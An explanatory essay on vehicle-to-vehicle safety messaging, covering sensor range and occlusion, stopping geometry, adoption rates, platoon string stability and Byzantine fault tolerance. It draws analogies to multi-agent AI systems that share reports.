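# Vehicle-to-vehicle communication beyond sensor range, and what it suggests for AI agents that rely on each other's reports

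## What vehicles tell each other, and why it is said to extend safety

In vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), nearby vehicles exchange safety data directly by radio. Each equipped vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking about ten times a second, and computers in the surrounding vehicles use this data to predict collisions and warn their drivers. Supporters expect V2V to prevent some crashes that radar and cameras cannot, because a vehicle can receive messages from vehicles its own sensors cannot detect. US research on the technology began in the mid-2000s. The fullest official case for it is *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), in which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to require V2V in all new cars and other light vehicles. The proposal never became a rule, but it explains the argument in enough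 detail to test.

Developers now run groups of AI agents that share information in a similar way. These agents are programs built on large language models that take actions and exchange messages, and each often has access to only part of the relevant information. They might benefit from one another's reports as vehicles are supposed to, and a false report might harm them in the same way. The comparison depends on what vehicles send and what the safety argument assumes.

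### Onboard sensors and their limits

Onboard sensing is detection by equipment that a vehicle carries, mainly lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar emits laser pulses and measures how long they take to bounce back. Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, uses millions of these pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the street. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves of millimetre length, and cameras record ordinary images. Waymo (2021) describes lidar as good at measuring depth and shape, cameras at capturing colour and signs, and radar at detecting moving objects and working in bad weather.

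All of these sensors have a limited range. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Harding, Powell and colleagues, 2014), a NHTSA review of whether V2V was ready for use, listed typical figures for the crash-warning sensors of the time. Long-range radar reached 200 metres but covered only 18 degrees, while short-range radar covered 56 degrees out to 60 metres. A pair of cameras reached about 150 metres, a single camera about 50, and lidar only 10.

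Occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's view by a building, a hill or another vehicle, is a separate limit. Harding and colleagues illustrated it with a drawing of a car in traffic. The car has a forward radar, a forward camera and two short-range radars at the rear corners. The vehicle directly ahead blocks the forward radar, and a truck blocks part of the camera's view. The car can reliably track only two of the vehicles in the scene, the one in front and one in its rear blind spot.

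Better sensors extend range but help much less with occlusion. Waymo (2024) gives a range of up to 500 metres for its sixth-generation system, far beyond the figures of ten years earlier, but a lidar with that range still cannot detect a car behind a warehouse.

### One message, from braking to warning

Vehicles share their data in a short broadcast called the basic safety message. Suppose a car brakes hard on a highway, with a truck behind it and a second car behind the truck. The braking car's computer takes speed and brake status from the car's internal data network and position from a GPS receiver, then enters them in the message's standard fields. NHTSA proposed minimum accuracies for these fields.

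| Field | Accuracy | What the receiver needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 millisecond | Placing all the other figures at a known moment |
| Position | 1.5 metres | Working out which lane the sender is in |
| Elevation | 3 metres | Telling a car on a bridge from one on the road below |
| Speed | 1 km/h | Predicting the sender's position |
| Heading | 2 degrees above 45 km/h, 3 degrees below | Predicting its direction |
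| Horizontal acceleration | 0.3 m/s² | Correcting the prediction for braking or speeding up |
| Yaw rate (rate of turning) | 0.5 degrees per second | Correcting the prediction for a bend or swerve |

The message also contains a random identity number, which changes every five minutes. It lets a receiver link successive messages from one car without learning whose car it is. A counter that runs from 0 to 127 shows when messages are missing. Other fields give the car's path over about the last 300 metres, its predicted path and the state of its lights. Flags mark events such as hard braking or an airbag deployment.

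The car sends a new message ten times a second, or less often if the radio channel is crowded. The data in each message may be at most 150 milliseconds old. At 108 km/h a car covers 3 metres between messages and 4.5 metres in 150 milliseconds, so a receiver has to project each reported position forward from its time stamp.

The 2017 design sent messages by dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi that operates near 5.9 gigahertz and needs no phone network. NHTSA proposed a minimum range of 300 metres in every direction, with fewer than 10 per cent of data packets lost. It based the distance on the most demanding warning, which tells drivers not to overtake into oncoming traffic. Two vehicles heading towards each other, each travelling at 60 miles an hour (97 km/h), close a gap of 300 metres in about 5.6 seconds.

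The United States has since replaced DSRC with a successor based on cellular technology, C-V2X. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the technical rules for it in its *Second Report and Order* (2024). New licences cover only C-V2X (FCC, 2025), and no renewed DSRC licence could run past 14 December 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*. The argument for V2V depends little on this change, since NHTSA had specified the same message content for any radio.

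When the message reaches the second car, an onboard computer checks its digital signature and compares the sender's position and motion with the car's own. The braking car is ahead, traveling in the same direction and slowing sharply, so the computer alerts the driver. This works even if the truck between them has no radio.

The basic calculation at an intersection compares arrival times. If one car is 60 metres from the crossing point at 15 metres per second and another is 80 metres away at 20 metres per second, both will arrive in four seconds unless one slows down. For a car on a curve, the computer can estimate the path as an arc of a circle whose radius is the car's speed divided by its yaw rate in radians per second. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and turning at 0.1 radians per second is on an arc with a radius of 150 metres. NHTSA left the design of the warnings to manufacturers,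 including how urgent a predicted conflict must be before the driver hears one.

Harding and colleagues identified three warnings that they thought no known onboard sensor could replicate:

- Emergency electronic brake light warns a driver that a vehicle farther ahead, possibly out of sight, is braking hard.
- Intersection movement assist warns a driver not to enter an intersection when a collision with a crossing vehicle is likely.
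- Left turn assist warns a driver not to turn left into the path of an oncoming vehicle.

### Reports about oneself and reports about others

The basic safety message is a form of state sharing, in which each vehicle reports facts about itself. The braking car in the example reports that it is braking but sends nothing about a tyre in the road or a nearby cyclist, even if its cameras have detected them.

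In cooperative perception, vehicles also report what they observe about other road users. A bus at a stop might detect a child stepping out in front of it and send the child's position to a car approaching from behind. The child carries no transmitter and the bus hides the child from the car's sensors, so neither state sharing nor onboard sensing would help the driver.

Designers of cooperative perception have to choose how much processing the sender does. The simplest messages contain finished detections, often boxes that mark each object's position and size. According to *SimBEV2X* (2026), which presents a dataset for this research, such messages are small and work between vehicles with different sensors and software. They also discard detail, and *SafeCoop* (2025) points out that the receiver has little opportunity to correct a mistake the sender made before transmission. At the other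 extreme, a vehicle can send its raw lidar points or images, which preserves the evidence but takes far more bandwidth, much of it for data the receiver doesn't need.

Most current research takes a middle course, according to the survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025). The sender's neural network turns the sensor data into features, a compressed numerical description of the scene. The receiver merges these with its own features before deciding what objects are present. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) formalizes this procedure. *SimBEV2X* reports that performance drops sharply unless all vehicles use the same network to produce the features. Competing manufacturers would find it hard to agree on one. Another survey, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), describes a shift from broadcasting everything to everyone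 toward selecting what to send and which vehicles to work with.

Cooperative perception covers people and objects that have no radio, as long as an equipped vehicle has them in view. But the receiver then depends on the sender to recognise them correctly, whereas in state sharing the sender only has to measure its own motion correctly.

### NHTSA's argument and its premises

NHTSA's argument was about state sharing. V2V radio signals cover 360 degrees, while a forward radar covers a narrow arc. They also let vehicles "see" around corners and through other vehicles, in the agency's phrase. The messages include driver actions such as braking and steering, which the agency said traditional sensors do not provide. Their range is 300 metres or more, "nearly double" that of some onboard systems then in use or expected soon. NHTSA added that snow, glare and dirt do not impair V2V as they do sensors.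 On this basis, it estimated that two of the warnings, for intersections and left turns, could eventually prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes a year.

The claim about range is the weakest of these. The long-range radar of 2014 already reached 200 metres, two-thirds of the V2V figure, and Waymo's newer system reaches farther than 300. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, objected at the time that onboard sensors might catch up during the years V2V needed to spread through the fleet. NHTSA replied that the two technologies would remain complementary. That reply holds up well for occlusion, since a longer-range sensor still needs a line of sight. V2V's advantage in reporting driver actions also depends partly on occlusion, because a camera can detect a brake light or turn signal that is in view.

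The conclusion that V2V makes driving safer needs four premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

V2V can warn a driver about another vehicle only if both have radios. If traffic mixes at random, both vehicles in an encounter will have one one time in a hundred when a tenth of all vehicles are equipped, and one time in four when half are. Harding and colleagues expected full coverage of the US fleet to take 37 years. NHTSA's main argument for a mandate was that buyers have little reason to pay for a radio while few others have one. Even full coverage would not help in crashes that involve only one vehicle, because there is no second vehicle to send a warning. These made up 31 per cent of the 5.5 million crashes that US police reported each year in 2010–2013.

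**The message arrives in time.** Vehicles send ten messages a second, so occasional losses matter little. If each message had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, three in a row would fail once in a thousand times. But losses are not independent when a building blocks the signal or hundreds of radios compete for one channel. NHTSA acknowledged that the 300-metre range shrinks in cities, where corners also hide the most traffic. Harding and colleagues calculated that a gridlocked interchange outside Washington could put more than 800 vehicles within range of a single radio. Tests by then had included up to 200 vehicles and had not saturated the channel.

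**The safety benefit depends on messages being true.** Unintentional errors come mainly from satellite positioning, which is less accurate in tunnels and among tall buildings. When positioning can identify a car's road but not its lane, intersection and emergency-brake warnings still work but forward-collision warnings do not, according to Harding and colleagues. Messages can also be false on purpose. The Automotive Safety Council, an industry group, told NHTSA that an attacker could feed bad data into a genuine device, which would then sign and send it, and that a car with automatic steering might swerve off the road to avoid a vehicle that did not exist.

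NHTSA suggested that V2V and onboard sensors could confirm each other's results, but this works only where both cover the same vehicle. A report from around a corner may be a single-witness report, meaning that only its sender could observe what it describes. The receiver has no other source for that information, so the report is valuable, but the receiver cannot check it directly.

A correct message improves safety only if the receiver acts well on it. In NHTSA's design the message only produces a warning, and a person still has to brake. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, listed getting drivers to respond appropriately among V2V's unsolved problems, along with radio interference, liability and privacy. False alarms make this harder if drivers learn to ignore the system. The equipment can also fail to react to good data. Early versions of left turn assist were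 active only when the turn signal was on, and many drivers do not signal in a lane reserved for turning. Automatic braking would remove the driver's delay, but NHTSA noted that satellite positioning was generally thought accurate enough for warnings and not for controlling the vehicle.

### The corresponding parts of a system of AI agents

A multi-agent AI deployment is a working system of two or more AI agents that have different inputs, exchange messages and act partly on them. Suppose an online shop uses three agents to maintain its website. One reads the server logs, another edits the code, and the third releases new versions to customers.

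An agent's counterpart to a sensor is anything that gives it information directly, such as a file it opens, a database query, a software test result, or a camera if the agent controls a robot. The message is the text or structured data that one agent passes to another, and the receiver is the agent that adds it to its working input and chooses an action. Occlusion corresponds to anything that keeps a relevant fact out of an agent's own inputs. In the shop, for example, the release agent doesn't have permission to open the server logs. Sensor range corresponds more loosely to the amount of material an agent can process at once, since a fact may be in a file that the agent is allowed to open but has no room to read.

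Both kinds of report occur in this system. If the code agent announces that it is rewriting the payment page, it shares its own state. If the log agent reports that customers' payments have begun to fail, it describes something it observed outside itself, as the bus does with the child.

NHTSA's premises must also hold for that last report. The log agent needs a channel to the release agent and a format the release agent can use. The report has to arrive before the next version goes out, and the failures it describes have to be real. The release agent then has to halt the release, without also halting it for every harmless alert.

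## What geometry and control theory show when every report is true

Suppose every message is accurate and every driver who gets a warning acts on it. A message can then prevent a crash only if it arrives while the car is still far enough from the hazard to stop. It adds to the car's own sensors only if they would not detect the hazard until the car was too close to stop.

### Stopping distance and sight distance

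During a reaction time t, a car at speed v covers a distance vt. If it then brakes at a constant deceleration a, it stops after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking takes a further v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on an open highway approaches a broken-down truck. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 45 metres before it starts to brake and another 75 before it stops, or 120 in all. The long-range radar of 2014 reached 200 metres, which leaves 80 to spare. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 195 metres and the margin shrinks to 5. A radar with a longer range would restore the margin, so a radio message adds little unless something hides the truck.

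A blind crossing is different. Two cars approach at right angles, each at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², each needs 15 metres to react and 16 to brake, about 31 in all. A building stands at the corner between them. Let p be the distance from the first car's path to the wall beside it, and q the distance from the second car's path to the wall facing it. When the first car is x metres short of the crossing point, its line of sight past the corner reaches y metres up the other road, where, by similar triangles,

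p/y + q/x = 1

Two cars on a collision course at equal speeds are always equally far from the crossing point, so x equals y and they come into view of each other when each is p + q metres from that point. If both paths run 7.5 metres from the walls, that distance is 15 metres. A driver who takes a second to react reaches the crossing point at full speed, before the brakes begin to work. Even if a computer reacted instantly, the car would need 16 metres to stop.

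At the last moment when a warning would help, each car is 31 metres from the crossing point and they are 44 metres apart in a straight line. That is about a seventh of the 300-metre range that NHTSA proposed, so even a badly weakened signal might get through. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) proposes using radio in this situation as an additional sensor for automatic emergency braking. (V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, covers messages from roadside equipment as well as from vehicles.)

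Overtaking requires much longer distances. A driver who spends 10 seconds in the opposite lane at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 250, so the road must be clear for 500 metres when the driver pulls out. A radio with a range of 300 metres gives six seconds' notice at that closing speed, so its warning may arrive when the driver is already alongside the slower vehicle. The driver could still drop back, but the radio couldn't confirm beforehand that there was room to pass. That would require a range of at least 500 metres.

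On country roads, hills and bends often hide stretches of road that are otherwise close enough to see. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) describes a warning system that calculates how far a driver can see along the opposite lane. Using a digital model of the ground and the objects on it, the system traces straight lines from one metre above the road to points farther and farther ahead until something blocks a line. It issues a warning if the visible distance is shorter than overtaking requires, or if there is an intersection within the required distance. The system needs no messages from other cars, but it can't detect oncoming ones.

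Whether a car can stop for an obstacle on an open road therefore depends on its sensor range. At a blind crossing, the outcome depends on occlusion. Overtaking depends on range where the road is straight and level, and on occlusion near a bend or the top of a hill.

A timely, accurate message does not guarantee a safe outcome, even at a crossing. *VAST* (2026) tested the driving program Autoware in a simulated intersection with poor visibility, where another vehicle ignored the traffic signal. V2X information cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 78 to 40 per cent. In several of the remaining collisions, accurate radio information about a distant vehicle led the car to slow down, and a nearer vehicle then drove into its path. The simulated vehicles never gave way to cars on their route, which is harsher than most real traffic.

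### Delay and lost messages

If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a receiver uses the position in a 100-millisecond-old message without correcting for the delay, it will place the car 3 metres behind its true position, twice the position error that NHTSA allowed. Projecting the position forward removes nearly all of this error. Even if the sender brakes at 6 m/s² during the delay, a projection that assumes constant speed is wrong by only 3 centimetres.

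The receiver can't recover the lost time so easily. It receives the braking report 100 milliseconds late. This delay adds to the reaction time t and lengthens the stopping distance by the same 3 metres. At the blind crossing, data 150 milliseconds old plus a 100-millisecond wait for the next message would add just under 4 metres to the 31. The warning would still be useful at 35 metres, well before the cars came into view at 15.

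Each lost message adds another 100 milliseconds of delay. Suppose the radios at the crossing first come within range when the cars are 100 metres apart. Each car is then 71 metres from the crossing point and covers 1.5 metres between messages, so it sends about 26 messages before reaching the 31-metre mark. If each message independently had an 80 per cent chance of failing, all 26 would fail about three times in a thousand, but they would all fail every time if the building blocked the signal for the whole approach.

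Measurements suggest that this second pattern is common. In *Exploring the Practical Limits of Cooperative Awareness in Vehicular Communications*, Boban and d'Orey (2015) analysed messages exchanged at four test sites in Europe and ran large simulations. They found that shadowing, the weakening of a signal by objects in its way, had the largest effect on whether messages arrived. Above a certain rate, sending messages more often did little to improve vehicles' awareness of their neighbours, and sending fewer messages at higher power worked better.

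### How much adoption is needed

If 30 per cent of vehicles are equipped, an equipped driver learns of 30 per cent of the others through state sharing. Cooperative perception can cover more, since a hidden car needs no radio of its own. If n vehicles have the object in view and each is equipped with probability p, the chance that at least one can report it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three viewers and 30 per cent adoption, this is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

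| Share of vehicles equipped | State sharing | Cooperative perception, three viewers | Cooperative perception, six viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The gain requires other vehicles nearby to act as viewers. When two cars approach a blind crossing with no other traffic around, no third vehicle can report either of them, so only state sharing can help. The formula also assumes that whether one vehicle has a radio is independent of whether the others do. If the three viewers are trucks from one company, they probably all have radios or all lack them, and the chance of a report falls back towards 30 per cent.

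Traffic itself supplies both the obstructions and the viewers. Wang, de Veciana and colleagues (2018), in *Performance and Scaling of Collaborative Sensing and Networking for Automated Driving Applications*, represented vehicles as discs of radius r scattered at random, with an average of λ per square metre. A line of sight of length d is clear only if no disc's centre lies within r of it. The area around the line where a centre would block it is 2rd + πr², so the chance of a clear view is

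e^(−λ(2rd + πr²))

Wang and colleagues modelled vehicles as discs with a radius of 1.67 metres. With one vehicle per 100 square metres, or roughly one every 25 metres in each lane, the chance of a clear view is 47 per cent at 20 metres, 17 per cent at 50 and 3 per cent at 100. A simulated six-lane freeway showed similar trends. In dense traffic, a single vehicle covered less than a fifth of the area within its sensors' range. If 20 per cent of vehicles shared their sensor data, coverage could rise from 20 to 80 per cent.

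Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion*, used a more detailed simulation of a four-lane highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, each with sensors that reached 200 metres in every direction. They counted a vehicle as known if the receiver placed it within 5 metres of its true position. With 30 per cent of vehicles equipped, the receiver knew of over 88 per cent of the others out to 300 metres, and with half equipped it knew of over 97 per cent. These results are close to the table's figures for six viewers, but they assume precise sensors. When the simulated sensors measured position much less accurately, the average share known never rose above about 80 per cent, even with every vehicle equipped.

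Roadside sensors can help while few vehicles have radios. In *A Cooperative Perception Environment for Traffic Operations and Control* (2022), a lidar in the middle of an intersection alone detected about 30 per cent of the traffic in the surrounding area. When 5 per cent of vehicles also shared their detections, coverage rose to nearly 50 per cent. If those vehicles shared only their own state, they would cover only 5 per cent of the traffic. For this reason, the survey *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) calls cooperative perception a strategic means of early deployment, though it notes that the extra messages take up radio capacity.

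Combining reports can also create an error that was in none of them. The receiving computer has to work out which reports describe the same car. If two cars are close together, it may match its own detection of one with a sender's report of the other. The method Mohammadisarab and colleagues used allows only one report from each sender per object, so the sender's other report is left unmatched and appears as an additional car. These "ghost objects" occurred even with low sensor noise and small satellite-positioning errors, but then only within the receiver's own sensor range, where it had its own detections to mismatch. Larger positioning errors produced many more ghosts but barely reduced the share of real vehicles detected. A ghost can make a car brake unnecessarily, so better coverage may come with more false alarms.

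None of these percentages is a crash rate. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) points out that better detection of occluded objects may not make a vehicle safer. It proposes adding up the risk from an object over the time it stays hidden. By this measure, a car that lingers in a blind spot can matter as much as one briefly hidden at a dangerous moment, and detecting many distant cars that pose no threat would count for little.

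### How disturbances travel along a line of cars

Messages can also help a driver who can see the car ahead clearly. In a line of cars, each follower reacts to the one in front, and small errors may grow from car to car. A slight change of speed at the front can then force hard braking farther back. Engineers call a line string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes along.

The simplest rule for automated following is to use radar to keep a fixed distance from the car ahead. In *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) proved that this rule cannot be string stable under any linear controller (one whose response scales with its input). Their proof assumes identical cars that use the same controller and know only their position relative to the car ahead.

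For example, suppose the car in front accelerates from 20 to 25 metres per second. The follower responds slightly late, so the gap widens. To restore the original gap, the follower must drive faster than 25 for a time. The next car then has to follow a larger change in speed than the first follower did, and it overshoots further.

The proof treats each disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. Let |T(ω)| be the factor by which an error oscillating at frequency ω grows from one car to the next. A value above 1 means amplification, and a value below 1 means damping. Because a car's position responds to its engine and brakes only through acceleration and then speed, any controller that keeps the car itself stable must satisfy

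∫ ln|T(ω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller damps errors. Cars are too sluggish to follow very fast oscillations, so they always damp those, which lowers the integral. Because the integral must be at least zero, the logarithm must be positive at some other frequency, where errors grow. Tuning the controller can move this amplification to a different frequency but cannot remove it.

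Seiler and colleagues worked out an example in which the largest factor was 1.21, for oscillations lasting just under seven seconds. At that rate an error grows to 2.6 times its size after five cars and 6.7 times after ten. They also simulated six cars 5 metres apart as the leader accelerated from rest to 20 metres per second, and the cars farthest back had the largest spacing errors. They noted that in a longer line the last cars would reach the limits of their engines or brakes, or collide.

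The constraint disappears if each car receives the leader's position by radio and corrects its distance to both the leader and the car ahead. It then no longer has to infer the leader's movements through a line of cars that each copy the one ahead imperfectly. When Seiler and colleagues gave the two corrections equal weight, the largest factor fell by half to 0.605, and an error shrank to about 8 per cent of its size after five cars. Using both corrections is a compromise, because following the leader alone would completely stop errors from passing down the line, but a car would then not respond when the one ahead unexpectedly slowed.

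Adding rear-facing radar does not solve the problem. Seiler and colleagues showed that if each car gives equal weight to the gaps in front and behind, the effect of disturbances still grows without limit as the line gets longer. This result covers controllers that do not also correct for errors accumulated over time.

Cars can achieve string stability without radio if they keep a constant time gap instead of a constant distance. With a one-second gap, a car should be 20 metres behind its predecessor at 20 metres per second and 25 metres behind at 25. When the predecessor speeds up and the gap widens, the follower should keep the wider gap, so it doesn't need to overshoot the predecessor's speed to close it. This spacing takes up more road. With radar alone, the time gap must be at least twice the actuation lag, the delay between a command to the engine or brakes and the car's response. *Mobility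 and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.2 to 0.5 seconds as typical lags for passenger cars, which means minimum gaps of 12 to 30 metres at highway speed.

Radio can shorten the time gap by carrying the predecessor's acceleration. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, derived a minimum gap of 2τ/(1 + k), where τ is the greatest possible actuation lag and k, which must be below 1, is the weight the controller gives to the reported acceleration. Even an ideal message can therefore at most halve the minimum gap. If each car uses the motion of r cars ahead, with weight k on the acceleration of each, the minimum falls to 4τ/((1 + r)(1 + rk)).

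Delay and loss reduce the gain. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2024) showed that a message delay of ℓ raises the single-predecessor limit to 2(τ + kℓ)/(1 + k), as long as the delay is not very long. Radio therefore improves on radar alone only if ℓ is shorter than τ. Vegamoor and colleagues found that if only a fraction γ of messages arrives, the limit is 2τ/(1 + γk). The table applies these formulas to cars with a lag of 0.5 seconds.

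| Information available to each car | Shortest time gap | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 1.00 s | 30 m |
| Predecessor's acceleration, k = 0.5 | 0.67 s | 20 m |
| The same, 100 milliseconds late | 0.73 s | 22 m |
| The same, 500 milliseconds late | 1.00 s | 30 m |
| The same, half the messages lost | 0.80 s | 24 m |
| Motion of three cars ahead, k = 0.25 each | 0.29 s | 9 m |

Vegamoor and colleagues checked the effect of loss by simulating six cars whose leader braked hard from 25 to 16 metres per second. Only 40 per cent of messages arrived, and the losses came in bursts. With k at 0.4, errors grew along the line at a gap of 0.75 seconds, which would have been stable with perfect reception, but shrank at 0.9 seconds. The formula describes average behaviour over many runs, so a long burst of losses during emergency braking could still lead to a worse result than it predicts.

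These limits also depend on how "stable" is defined. Under the stricter definitions in *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018), cars still need a time gap even when they receive messages from the car ahead. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) analysed disturbances that act on every car, not only the leader. When the spacing rule included information from the leader, the line of cars met that paper's definition of string stability. Without that information, the paper proved only the weaker property that disturbances do not grow without bound.

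A string-stable line of cars can still crash in an emergency. If two cars at 30 metres per second begin braking at the same instant, the front one at 8 m/s² and the rear one at 6 m/s², the rear car needs almost 19 metres more to stop. If the gap was 9 metres, it will hit the front car even with perfect messages. Vegamoor and colleagues simulated emergency stops by six cars with randomly chosen braking ability and a one-second gap. They ran the simulation 10,000 times with radar only and 10,000 times with perfect communication added. Communication reduced both the chance of a collision and the number of collisions in the runs that had one, but some collisions still happened.

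### Will better sensors close the gap?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warned that onboard sensors might catch up with V2V, and their range largely has. On a straight, level road, Waymo's 500-metre sensor range would barely cover the overtaking example, while NHTSA's minimum radio range would not.

Longer sensor range doesn't help at the blind crossing, where the visible distance depends only on the positions of the cars and the walls. It helps very little in dense traffic. In the example based on Wang and colleagues' model, the chance of a clear view is 3 per cent at 100 metres and about 0.1 per cent at 200, so a sensor with twice the range would detect hardly anything more. Better sensor placement helps with some occlusion. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* separates blind spots caused by the car's own structure, such as a roof pillar,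 from those caused by other road users. An extra camera can remove a blind spot behind a pillar but not one behind a truck.

The objection is stronger if the car can change its speed. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulated an automated car driving over the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden on the other side. The car could not stop in time when its planner considered only visible obstacles, but it could when the planner allowed for a hidden vehicle and slowed down before the crest. This approach needs no radio and works equally well for pedestrians, cyclists and cars without transmitters.

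A car that slows down at every obstructed place loses time even when nothing is there. At the blind crossing, it would have to slow to about 7.3 metres per second (26 km/h), roughly half its normal speed, to be able to stop for another car approaching at 15 metres per second. With messages between cars, it could slow only when another car is coming.

But this saving is safe only if hearing no message means the road is clear. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that another car is approaching. If 30 per cent of cars are equipped and every message gets through, hearing nothing lowers that chance to 7.2 per cent. If 90 per cent are equipped, it falls to 1.1 per cent. Until nearly all cars are equipped, drivers have good reason to slow down when warned, but hearing nothing is a poor reason to maintain their speed.

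Better sensors could also capture some of the benefit of V2V in a line of cars. In Ma and colleagues' formulas, the gain comes from promptly knowing the acceleration of the car in front, so a sensor that could estimate it within 100 milliseconds would permit the same gap as a message with that delay. The motion of cars farther ahead is harder to sense because the car in front usually blocks the view.

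## What theory shows when some reports are false

So far every message has been accurate. In this section, a few participants send false ones, by fault or on purpose, and nobody else knows who they are. Computer scientists and control engineers have proved how many such participants a group can tolerate. The limits depend on whether the group needs to take the same action, agree on a number or find out what is actually on the road.

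### Agreeing on what a sender said

Two cars that meet at a junction may collide if a third vehicle tells each of them that it has priority. To be safe, the two cars need to agree on what the third vehicle reported. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this kind of problem as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A traitor can send anything, including different orders to different people. Engineers call such behaviour a Byzantine fault, after the paper.

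The basic version assumes that every general can contact every other directly, that messages arrive unaltered, and that the receiver knows who sent each message and can detect a missing one. A lieutenant can still lie about what the commander told him, because a relayed order comes with no proof.

Three generals cannot solve the problem if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2, the traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that he received an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the loyal commander ordered it.

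Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently, whatever procedure they use.

A fourth general makes agreement possible. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, who tell one another what they received and follow the majority, or retreat if there is none. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same choice.

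In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could solve the three-general problem by each simulating a third of that group, but that problem has no solution. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same bound applies even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Agreement also takes time, because the procedure needs f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f traitors. Ten vehicles that allow for three traitors need four rounds and up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. Vehicles could combine many of these messages into one broadcast, but at ten broadcasts a second, four rounds still take 0.4 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time.

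### What signatures prove

The 3f + 1 limit no longer applies if the generals sign their orders, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and anyone can check it. In the three-general case, the lieutenants show each other their signed orders. If the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", both lieutenants can see that the commander is a traitor and follow the default. Lamport and colleagues proved that a signed procedure works for any number of traitors.

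A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. A genuine device that receives bad data will still sign it, as the Automotive Safety Council warned NHTSA.

Agreement without signatures has the same limitation. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their procedures only ensure that all processors use the same value. Ten cars could agree that a sender reported a clear road while a truck was standing in it. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommended several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system.

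### Discarding extreme values

Suppose several cars have each measured the distance from a road sign to the end of a traffic queue and must agree on one figure. Each could repeatedly average its own figure with its neighbours' figures. But if a single car kept sending the same false figure, all the others would eventually converge on that figure.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a safer rule. Each participant allows for up to F misbehaving neighbours. It discards the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of those below, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own. For example, if F is 1 and a car whose own value is 500 metres receives 490, 510, 520 and 900, it discards 490 and 900 and changes its value to 510.

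This rule keeps honest participants within the range of their own starting values. An attacker can still choose where in that range they end up by picking a value and never changing it. The analysis assumes that participants update at the same time and that F really is an upper limit. It allows for attackers who know the whole network and work together.

The network also needs enough connections of the right kind. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of participants, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. In their example of a network that looks well connected but fails, eight participants form two groups of four, and each participant is connected to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. If F is 2 and the groups start with different values, every participant discards both outside values as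 extreme, so the groups never agree even when nobody misbehaves.

The exact condition depends on where the attackers are and whether they can tell different neighbours different things, which is harder by radio broadcast than by private message.

| Misbehaving participants | Condition for agreement |
|---|---|
| At most F in the network, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | For any two separate groups, either every member of one has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group, or at least F + 1 members of the two groups combined do (necessary and sufficient) |
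| At most F among any honest participant's neighbours, each sending the same value to all | The network is (2F + 1)-robust (sufficient; some 2F-robust networks fail) |
| At most F in the network or among any honest participant's neighbours, free to send different values to different neighbours | The honest participants on their own form an (F + 1)-robust network (necessary and sufficient) |

If all n participants are connected to one another, the last condition gives the same bound as the generals' problem. The n − F honest participants form a network whose robustness is half their number, rounded up. That robustness reaches F + 1 only if n is at least 3F + 1.

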